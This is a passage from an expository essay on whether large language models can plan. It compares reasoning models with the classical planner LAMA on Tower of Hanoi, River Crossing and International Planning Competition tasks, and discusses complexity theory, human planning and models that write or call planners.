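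Occasional random slips don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that solves five discs 95% of the time, and is equally likely to go wrong at every move, should solve eight discs about 66% of the time. The observed success rate with eight discs is close to zero, so the error rate per move must rise with the number of discs. Choosing a move in Hanoi takes hardly more work with eight discs than with five, but keeping track of the position may well be harder.

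Lawsen's other objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the study had counted models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position, which removes the problem of long outputs. The model still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving discs back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

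The results on River Crossing were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved three pairs with a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had collapsed. It also reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, using few tokens. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble and used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

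This is the clearest case so far in which accuracy and token use vary with how tight the constraints are rather than with the size of the puzzle. A complexity limit would produce a similar pattern, but this puzzle is tiny. Ten people and a boat have at most 2,048 combinations of positions, so an ordinary search would finish instantly and a model could write out every state within its token limit.

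### Frontier models against LAMA

Competition problems are a more demanding test than PlanBench. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with the planner LAMA on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The tasks follow the competition's range of sizes, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 78 boxes in Sokoban.

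Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, the standard file format for planning problems, along with a list of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. A separate program checked every plan. The planning program LAMA ran on a single processor core with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, and stopped at the first plan it found. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names in the PDDL.

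GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA 204. A later version of the study, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat both LAMA and a newer planner, Scorpion Maidu.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | Unaffected |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | Unaffected |
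| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Replacing the names in a planning task with random ones now hurts models much less than it used to. With random names, R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random names in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, where it went from 21 solved tasks to 28. Some of that improvement may be luck, since each task was attempted only once. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used many more tokens on the tasks with random names.

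The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Largest tasks | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
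| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

Worst-case complexity did not determine the models' scores. GPT-5 solved only a third of the tasks in Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete, but it did slightly worse in Rovers, where a planner can achieve the goals one at a time. Miconic requires no search, because a lift can carry passengers individually with at most four actions each, yet GPT-5 failed on 10 of the 45 tasks. Those failures must come from the length of the plan or from mistakes in keeping track of the situation.

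GPT-5 and LAMA fail on different tasks. GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, while LAMA solved only a third of them, and GPT-5 solved three Floortile tasks that LAMA could not. These comparisons are rough because the domains differ in size as well as kind. The published scores don't show whether the models failed on the tasks that need the most search.

Some of the valid plans have more than 500 steps. To have an even chance of finishing a plan that long, a model must average fewer than about one uncorrected mistake per 700 steps. The models that Apple tested could not complete a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution, so their failure was not due to a fixed property of transformers.

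Matching LAMA took far more computing power. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and GPT-5's run cost about $100. In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez (2025) put language models into robot planning systems and ran 13,750 trials with a limit of five minutes each. These systems solved fewer problems than engineered planners, mostly because they ran out of time. Versions that answered directly generally did at least as well as versions that reasoned first, because the surrounding system could check many quick guesses.

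No published study yet appears to compare LAMA with GPT-6 or Claude Fable, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest recent evidence is *PetriBench* (2026), which uses Petri nets. A Petri net has places that hold counters and transitions that remove counters from some places and add them to others, much as STRIPS actions make facts false and true. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, fell mostly smoothly as the nets became more complex, with no single point of collapse.

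### Token use as problems get harder

Several studies from 2026 checked whether Apple's finding about declining effort holds for other models and tasks. *SokoBench* used Sokoban puzzles in corridors of increasing length. As in Apple's study, accuracy started high and then fell steeply to zero, but the number of tokens kept rising almost linearly. A longer corridor mainly adds moves, not choices, so *SokoBench* also tests plan length more than search.

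*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles ranging from trivial to hard for humans. As the puzzles got harder, the models used more tokens and their accuracy fell steeply. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varied the number of steps in a logical proof and found that the effect on output length depended on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote only slightly more as the number of steps increased. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the most at about 16 steps and less beyond that, while Qwen3.5 kept writing more as steps were added.

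| Study | What varied | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues, o1-preview | Number of blocks and plan length together | Fell from 97.8% to 23.6% | Rose with plan length, then levelled off (Mystery version) |
| Shojaee and colleagues, several models | Size of the puzzle | Fell to nearly zero | Rose, then fell |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, River Crossing | Number of pairs and size of the boat | Lowest where constraints were tightest | Highest on the same puzzles |
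| *SokoBench*, three reasoning models | Corridor length | Fell to zero | Rose almost linearly |
| *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 | Graded difficulty | Fell from 83.8% to 5.7% | Rose |
| *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Proof depth | Fell | Rose slightly, staying below 20,000 |

Only some models, therefore, reduce their effort as problems get harder. Most write more, though often not enough to solve the problems. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* takes failures at large token counts as a sign of fundamental limits on reasoning. These failures don't establish such limits, because a model can waste any number of tokens on a bad approach. The kind of limit the theorems describe would appear in the number of tokens that successful solutions need.

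*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* tested Gemini 3.0 on Blocksworld and on the same problems rewritten as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks. The model often found plans at or near the shortest possible length. Although finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, the study did not observe a "hard computational cliff", most likely because the instances it used were not among the hard ones.

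### Answers without intermediate tokens

The bound on a single forward pass also implies that a model should fail on large problems outside TC0 when it generates no intermediate tokens, and that its performance should recover when it generates enough of them. Turning off a model's reasoning comes close to testing this.

*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) shows how much intermediate tokens can matter. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the study's mazes with no reasoning, 92 with low reasoning effort and 96 with medium. But the Claude models solved between two and six at every setting, so extra sequential steps were not enough on their own.

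*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment. With reasoning disabled, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of random guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning enabled, it was nearly perfect, and its token count rose in proportion to the size of the problem. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it did well without reasoning, and its token count did not rise for longer lists.

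The circuit bound does not explain all of these failures, though they resemble what it would predict. One of the tasks that GPT-5.2 failed without reasoning was majority, deciding which of two symbols is more common in a string. Majority is in TC0, so the bound does not rule it out, and trained models evidently fail well before they reach the limits of TC0. The study instead relies on a theory about how much information attention can carry from one part of the input to another.

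### Data that would reveal a complexity limit

The result that best fits a complexity explanation comes from small open models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions apply now or what an action changes. Others were about the whole state space, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts every plan must achieve on the way to the goal (landmarks).

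Statistical analysis of the answers suggested two separate abilities that roughly match this division. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely affected the second. There is a similar division in complexity theory, where checking whether an action applies is trivial but deciding whether a fact is reachable is PSPACE-complete in general.

The match is suggestive, but other findings in the study complicate it. Huang and colleagues had the models keep files of the states they still had to explore, those they had visited and the dead ends. If the models had lacked only memory and sequential steps, the files should have helped. They did not improve overall accuracy over ordinary chain of thought for seven of the eight models that could use them. A simple classifier using the models' internal vectors judged candidate answers with 66% accuracy, while the models' own judgements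 were right 50% of the time. So at least some of the errors came from failing to use information that the models already had.

A better test would vary the difficulty of the search while keeping names, domain and plan length the same. Random satisfiability problems offer a way to do this. In 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables or their negations. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) explains that formulas with few clauses per variable are easy because almost any assignment works, and those with many are easy because contradictions appear quickly. The hard formulas lie in between, near 4.27 clauses per variable (about 128 clauses for 30 variables), where about half of all formulas have a solution. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) also uses this peak in difficulty to test language models.

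Random Boolean formulas can be turned into planning problems for testing language models. In Bäckström and Jonsson's construction, the first action commits the planner to proving either that a formula is satisfiable or that it isn't. As clauses are added to a random formula, this choice would go from easy to hard and back to easy. If accuracy fell and then recovered as clauses were added, input length could not explain the drop, because the inputs would keep getting longer. Giving the models enough tokens to search, and repeating the test with more variables, would then show how fast the number of tokens needed to choose the correct first action grows where the problems are hardest.

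A complexity limit would make the required computation grow exponentially, or at least faster than any polynomial, and familiar names or better training would not prevent this for long. Conventional planners would slow down on the same problems. None of the planning studies above reports such growth. River Crossing has the dip and the recovery, but only at sizes where exhaustive search is trivial.

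Even a clear result of this kind would show a limit that transformers share with every known algorithm. To find a limit specific to a single forward pass, researchers would have to turn reasoning off and compare tasks of equal length inside and outside TC0. The models would have to succeed on the tasks inside TC0 and fail on those outside it, but GPT-5.2 fails on majority, which is inside TC0.

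## How general human and machine planners are in practice

One reply to the complexity argument is that if being able to plan means solving every instance, then neither people nor the planning program LAMA can plan. This reply is largely right, because even the best planning programs fail on many competition tasks. But unlike language models, LAMA always finds a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory, and returns only valid plans.

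### How LAMA searches

LAMA starts from the initial state and keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the most promising state from the list, works out where each available action leads, and adds any new states. It uses two heuristics to estimate how promising each state is.

FF, a planner from 2000, estimates how many actions remain by assuming that actions never make facts false, finding a plan for this easier problem in polynomial time, and counting its actions. In a Blocksworld problem where C starts on A and B is by itself, the goal might be to have A on B and B on C. Once C is on the table, the planner could move B onto C or A onto B. If it moves B, the estimate for the rest is one action. If it moves A, the estimate is two, moving A back to the table and then B onto C. The real number is three, since A must then return to B, but in the easier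 problem A still counts as being on B after it has moved away. The estimates therefore correctly favour moving B first.

The other estimate uses landmarks, which *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) defines as formulas that must be true in every solution. In the example, "A is clear" is a landmark because A has to move and starts with C on top of it. LAMA counts the landmarks it still has to reach. After finding a plan, it keeps searching for better ones until it is stopped. Each new search relies less on the estimates than the one before (*LAMA 2008 and 2011*, 2011).

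The estimates mainly affect the order in which LAMA explores states. LAMA can discard a state if even the easier problem has no solution from there, since the real problem then has none either. The number of states is finite, so the search eventually reaches a goal or proves that no plan exists by running out of states. Planning researchers call a planner complete if it always finds a plan when there is one.

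This guarantee assumes enough memory to store the states. 8 gigabytes hold roughly 170 million states at 50 bytes each, and 27 true-or-false facts are enough to produce 134 million possible states. LAMA can solve problems with hundreds of facts only because its estimates let it skip nearly all the states.

### Planners in competition

The International Planning Competition tests what machine planners can do with fixed time and memory. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest one. Each planner had 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task, or 5 minutes in the "agile" track, which rewarded speed. The 140 tasks came from seven new domains, with 20 from each.

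Ragnarok, the winner of the optimal planning track, solved 77 of the tasks. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that a blind search, which uses no estimates, solved 50. Eleven of the 22 entrants solved fewer than the blind search. Half the entrants had trouble with conditional effects, which the Rubik's Cube tasks required, but the eleven that trailed blind search would have done so even without those tasks.

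The organisers ran the version of LAMA that won in 2011, but only as a baseline. No entrant beat its score in the agile track, and only three beat it in the satisficing track.

In *Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023*, Büchner, Christen and colleagues (2023) explain their planner's failures. The planner, Stone Soup, runs several search algorithms one after another. It came second in the satisficing and agile tracks and seventh in the optimal track.

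| Track | Time limit | Tasks solved | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 30 minutes | 81 | 37 | 22 |
| Agile | 5 minutes | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Optimal | 30 minutes | 61 | 54 | 25 |

Stone Soup solved only 11 more tasks in the satisficing track than in the agile track, although the tasks were the same and it had six times as long. Its preprocessing also differed slightly between the two tracks. Some runs ended before the search began. In Labyrinth, where a robot has to escape from a maze that keeps changing, the satisficing version started searching on only the four smallest of the 20 tasks. On the rest, it ran out of memory while translating the problem into its internal form.

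A planner's success in one domain is a poor predictor of its success in another. Scorpion Maidu, a joint winner of the satisficing track, scored 19.6 out of 20 on fitting quantum circuits to hardware and zero on Labyrinth. Another entry, Hapori, scored 14.1 on Labyrinth and zero on quantum circuits. Taitler and colleagues warn that the seven domains don't represent all possible tasks. The overall failure rate also depends on how large the organisers make the tasks.

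Planners have nevertheless improved a lot. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from ten competitions on the same modern computers, with tasks from 42 domains. The three planners from 1998 solved about 40 tasks each. FF, from 2000, solved 537, the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. Faster hardware can't explain this difference. But newer planners aren't better at everything. System R, also from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20.

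### Why many competition problems are tractable

Planning programs do as well as they do in competitions partly because most competition domains are easier than planning in general, which Bylander proved is PSPACE-complete.

*On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) analyses transport domains from the 1998 and 2000 competitions. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) does the same for the next two competitions. The table gives some of the results.

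| Domain | Does a plan exist? | Does a plan of at most k actions exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| PSR (restoring a power network) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Logistics, Grid, Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel), Freecell (a card game) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
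| Pipesworld (pumping oil products through pipes) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Airport (moving aircraft on the ground) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the first three rows, a polynomial-time method can also produce a plan. In Logistics, for instance, the planner can deliver the packages one at a time. A shortest plan is harder to find because the planner has to choose an order of stops that minimizes return visits.

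Fuel limits can make it hard to find any plan at all. Suppose a truck has to take a parcel to every town on a map, and each town has enough fuel for one departure. The truck can't leave any town twice, so it needs a route that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a route is NP-complete.

Helmert notes that FF and similar planners did very well in the domains where it is easy to find a plan but hard to find a shortest one. They ran into unrecognised dead ends (states that look promising but from which no plan exists) in exactly the domains where finding any plan is NP-hard. This pattern matches the complexity results well.

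PSR and Airport show that this explanation has limits. In PSR, a simple greedy strategy produces a shortest plan, yet Helmert reports that the domain was very hard for planners at the time. The strategy only helps a general planner that discovers it. Airport is PSPACE-complete, and its shortest plans can be exponentially long. But its competition tasks include real traffic data from Munich Airport, and a real airport need not resemble the contrived layouts in a hardness proof.

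### When FF's estimate leads to the goal

A general planner can fail in a domain that has a fast specialized method, because its success also depends on the shape of the search space. In *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, Hoffmann (2005) studied this shape in 30 domains, including all those from the first four planning competitions. The analysis assumes an ideal version of the estimate used by the planner FF, which is the length of a shortest plan when actions never make facts false. Computing this length is NP-hard, so FF approximates it.

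From its current state, the planner FF checks all states one step away, then two steps away, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimated distance to the goal. It moves there and repeats the search. If there are 100 actions to choose from and a better state is never more than two steps away, each search checks at most about 10,000 action sequences. But if the distance to a better state can grow with the size of the problem, the number of sequences can grow exponentially.

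Hoffmann checks for three obstacles:

- Unrecognised dead ends are absent in 24 of the 30 domains. They do occur in Airport, where two aircraft can block each other for good although the estimate lets them pass through one another.
- In 17 of those 24, the planner can always get out of a local minimum, a region surrounded by states with higher estimates, within a fixed number of steps. This number is the same however large the problem is, and 13 of the 17 domains have no local minima at all.
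- In 12 of those 17, the same is true of flat regions, where all neighbouring states have the same estimate.

FF's search takes polynomial time in those 12 domains if it has the ideal estimate. In Logistics, the search never needs more than one step without progress before a step that lowers the estimate.

Towers of Hanoi has no local minima, but it has very large flat regions. The ideal estimate is the number of discs not yet in their final position. With ten discs, it stays at ten until the largest disc reaches its peg, which takes 512 moves. The puzzle is very easy for someone who knows the rule, but this estimate gives a planner almost no guidance.

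Blocksworld with a robot arm does have local minima. Suppose the arm is holding C, B is on A, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm should first put C on the table, but this raises the estimated number of remaining actions from three to four. Putting C on B keeps the estimate at three, although the arm will have to pick C up again.

The result depends on an estimate that no planner can compute quickly in general, so FF approximates it. Hoffmann proves that the approximation recognises exactly the same dead ends, and in a large set of experiments it kept most of the estimate's other good properties in many domains. The result therefore explains much of FF's success. It explains less about planners such as LAMA, which use other estimates and a different search.

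### Complexity when plans are short

Parameterized complexity offers another explanation for why real planning problems can be easier than the worst case. Most of the difficulty may come from some feature of an instance, such as the length of its plan. If so, instances where that feature is small may be easy even if they are large in other ways.

With m possible actions, trying every plan of k steps takes mᵏ attempts. For 1,000 actions and ten steps, that is 10³⁰. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a time that doesn't have k in the exponent of m, such as 2ᵏ × m², which is about a billion operations for the same example.

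Bäckström, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to planning in *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012), with plan length as the parameter. They found that planning in general is complete for the class W[2], so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. W[2] has a role here similar to that of NP in ordinary complexity theory.

Planning becomes fixed-parameter tractable if only one action can bring about each change to a fact. A planner can then work backwards from the goal. When it needs a fact to become true, it has no choice about which action to use. It only has to decide whether an action already in the plan will do and how to order the steps, and the number of these choices depends on k, not on the number of actions available. Bäckström and colleagues show that a well-known kind of planner needs only a simple heuristic to take advantage of this.

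The result applies to large problems with short plans. It doesn't help with long plans, such as those for the binary counter. Real domains also often have several actions with the same effect; in Logistics, for example, any truck in a city can bring a package to the airport.

### Human planners

Bylander begins the 1994 paper on STRIPS by remarking that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computation. A person who examined one state per second without sleeping would need 34 years to examine every state of a problem with 30 facts. People plan in situations that take more than 30 facts to describe, so they must be doing something other than exhaustive search.

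In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij develops the thesis that people can compute only functions that need a realistic amount of time and memory, so a theory of the mind that requires more must be wrong. She argues that polynomial time is too strict a test and proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. Under that test, people may be able to solve a problem that is hard in general, as long as whatever makes it hard stays small in everyday life.

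If the thesis is true, people are not general planners. They solve some easier problem whose solutions usually match those of general planning in the situations they meet.

One objection is that worst-case results don't matter for people if they never meet the worst cases. Van Rooij replies that theorists should then specify which cases people can handle, because that restricted problem is the one people actually solve. Another objection is that people use rules of thumb that sometimes fail. But a rule that sometimes fails doesn't compute the original function, so accepting this objection means accepting that people don't solve the hard problem. A third objection is that the brain works in parallel, but this helps less than one might think because each extra fact can double the number of states. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could examine states on its own, together they could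 handle only about 36 more facts than a single neuron.

These answers seem right about what people compute exactly, but they don't show that people plan badly. If planning required solving every instance consistently, no human being would ever have been able to plan, which is a good reason to reject that definition.

### What completeness and soundness add

A critic of language models can accept all this and still argue that LAMA is a general planner in a way that these models are not. Unlike a single forward pass, LAMA searches for longer on harder instances and is sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid.

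Reasoning models are in between. Many write more on harder problems, though some give up early, and they may return an invalid plan however much they have written. The table assumes that the programs have no bugs, but Fišer and Pommerening report that some of the competition planners still had bugs.

| System | More sequential steps on harder instances? | Every answer correct? | Finds a plan whenever one exists? |
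|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA with unlimited time and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LAMA with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes | Yes, up to the limits | Yes, when it gives one | No |
| Transformer that decides plan existence in one pass | No | No | Does not write a plan |
| Reasoning model | Often | No | No |
| Reasoning model whose plans a program checks | Often | Yes, when it returns a plan | No |

Soundness is easy to add to a language model. With a program that checks its plans, as in LLM-Modulo, the model is as sound as LAMA on any plan short enough to write out, and the remaining difference between them is completeness.

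A planning method can be complete and still be useless in practice. For example, a program could write random sequences of actions and check each one until one works. If a plan exists, the program will almost certainly find one eventually, but with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps and only one valid plan, it needs about 10²⁰ attempts on average. A language model that samples its output can be complete in the same sense for plans that fit in its output, as long as no token ever has zero probability and attempts are unlimited, but this is not a good reason to trust it.

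LAMA's completeness is still more useful than that of random guessing. LAMA never has to explore the same state twice in a single search, so its search time has an upper limit. If it runs out of states without finding a plan, it has also shown that the problem is unsolvable. Random guessing can't show this, and neither can a language model that only proposes plans to a checker.

LAMA often reaches its time or memory limit without finding a plan or proving that none exists. The user then knows that it has failed and can give it more time or memory. A reasoning model whose output is not checked may instead return an invalid plan that looks correct. This difference in reliability matters a great deal if someone is going to carry out the plan, but it does not affect which problems the two can solve within the same limits.

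### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "general planner" for different things.

A planner is general in principle if it can solve every instance given unlimited time and memory. LAMA is general in this sense. A transformer limited to one forward pass isn't, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. With unlimited chain of thought, some setting of a transformer's weights would make it general, but nobody has shown that any deployed model has such weights. Reading LAMA's algorithm is enough to establish that it is general, but there is no comparable way to establish this for a trained network with billions of weights.

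A planner with finite resources is general if it can solve every instance up to a useful size within a practical time limit. The competition results show that LAMA and its successors can't do this, and people can't either. If the time limit is polynomial in the size of the instance, no program can do it unless P = PSPACE. A language model's failure to do it is therefore not a weakness specific to transformers.

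Finally, a planner can be general on typical instances if it solves most of the problems people give it, in many domains and without special preparation. Only testing can show whether a planner does this, and the result depends on which problems count as typical. By this standard, the best language models are now comparable to classical planners. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as the classical planner LAMA in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues.

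The complexity argument proves that a single transformer pass is not a general planner in principle. People who conclude from it that language models can't plan usually mean that they fail on typical instances, which the proof doesn't address. Others reply that no practical planner solves every problem. That is true of any planner with finite resources, but it doesn't show that a language model is as general in principle as LAMA, or that its answers deserve the same trust.

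### Models that write or call planners

Language models can now write and run programs, which changes what the theorems imply about their ability to plan. A model can copy a planning problem into a file, run LAMA on it and return the result. The bound on a single forward pass still applies to each token, but no single pass has to answer a hard question. The model can even call LAMA every time, so that deciding whether to call it takes no computation.

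The model can also write its own planner instead of using an existing one. A complete program that explores states in order of their distance from the start takes a few dozen lines. The program is the same for every planning problem, so a model can memorize it. If the model writes it correctly and runs it on a computer with unlimited memory, the combined system is general in principle.

When a transformer uses tools, complexity theory applies to the whole system, including every pass of the model and every program it runs. Tools remove the limit specific to transformers, but unless P = PSPACE, no planner can decide in polynomial total time whether a plan exists for every instance.

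LAMA is arguably doing the planning in such a system, so an experiment on what the model has learned should take its tools away. A test of what an AI agent can do should include its tools, just as a test of an airport's planning staff would let them use their software. A comparison between a language model and a person is fair only if both have tools or neither does.

An agent that calls a planner can still give a wrong answer. LAMA returns a valid plan for the problem in the file. If the model has left out a precondition or misread the goal, the plan may fail in the real world, and neither LAMA nor a plan checker that uses the same file will detect the error.

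A model can also build part of a planner. Jendrik Seipp argued in an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that this is usually better than using the model as the planner. Seipp said that the newest models beat the strongest classical planners in several domains, but that having them write components is faster and cheaper and uses far less energy. The resulting planner can also keep its guarantees.

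In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help a planner find optimal plans. The standard search method A\* finds a lowest-cost plan if its estimates are admissible, meaning that they never exceed the true remaining cost. An arbitrary formula written by a model might not meet this condition. Phung and colleagues therefore have the model write a program that only chooses patterns, which are small parts of the problem to consider separately. Estimates based on these patterns are admissible because the cost of solving a part can't exceed the cost of solving the whole.

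Adding the estimates for separate parts of a task can overestimate the total. If a truck has to take two packages to the same town, the whole job takes five actions (two loads, one drive and two unloads). Each package on its own takes three, so adding them gives six. The planner avoids this by counting the drive only once. It does this whatever patterns the model chooses, so a poor choice can slow down the search but can't make A\* return a suboptimal plan. In several domains, the programs solved as many tasks as the best general methods and took much less time per state.

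*LeanPlan* (2026) gives the model more freedom. AI coding agents write an estimate for a domain and a proof that the estimate is admissible, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. The agents succeeded in all 13 domains tried. With these estimates, the planner usually explored fewer states than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and solved more tasks overall.

The proofs, however, cover only tasks that meet certain assumptions about the domain, and in a domain called Cisterns these assumptions excluded some of the test tasks. The proofs don't certify that a task is unsolvable, and they rely on unchecked software, including the part that reads the problem file. Within these limits, the user doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the estimate, because Lean has checked the proof.
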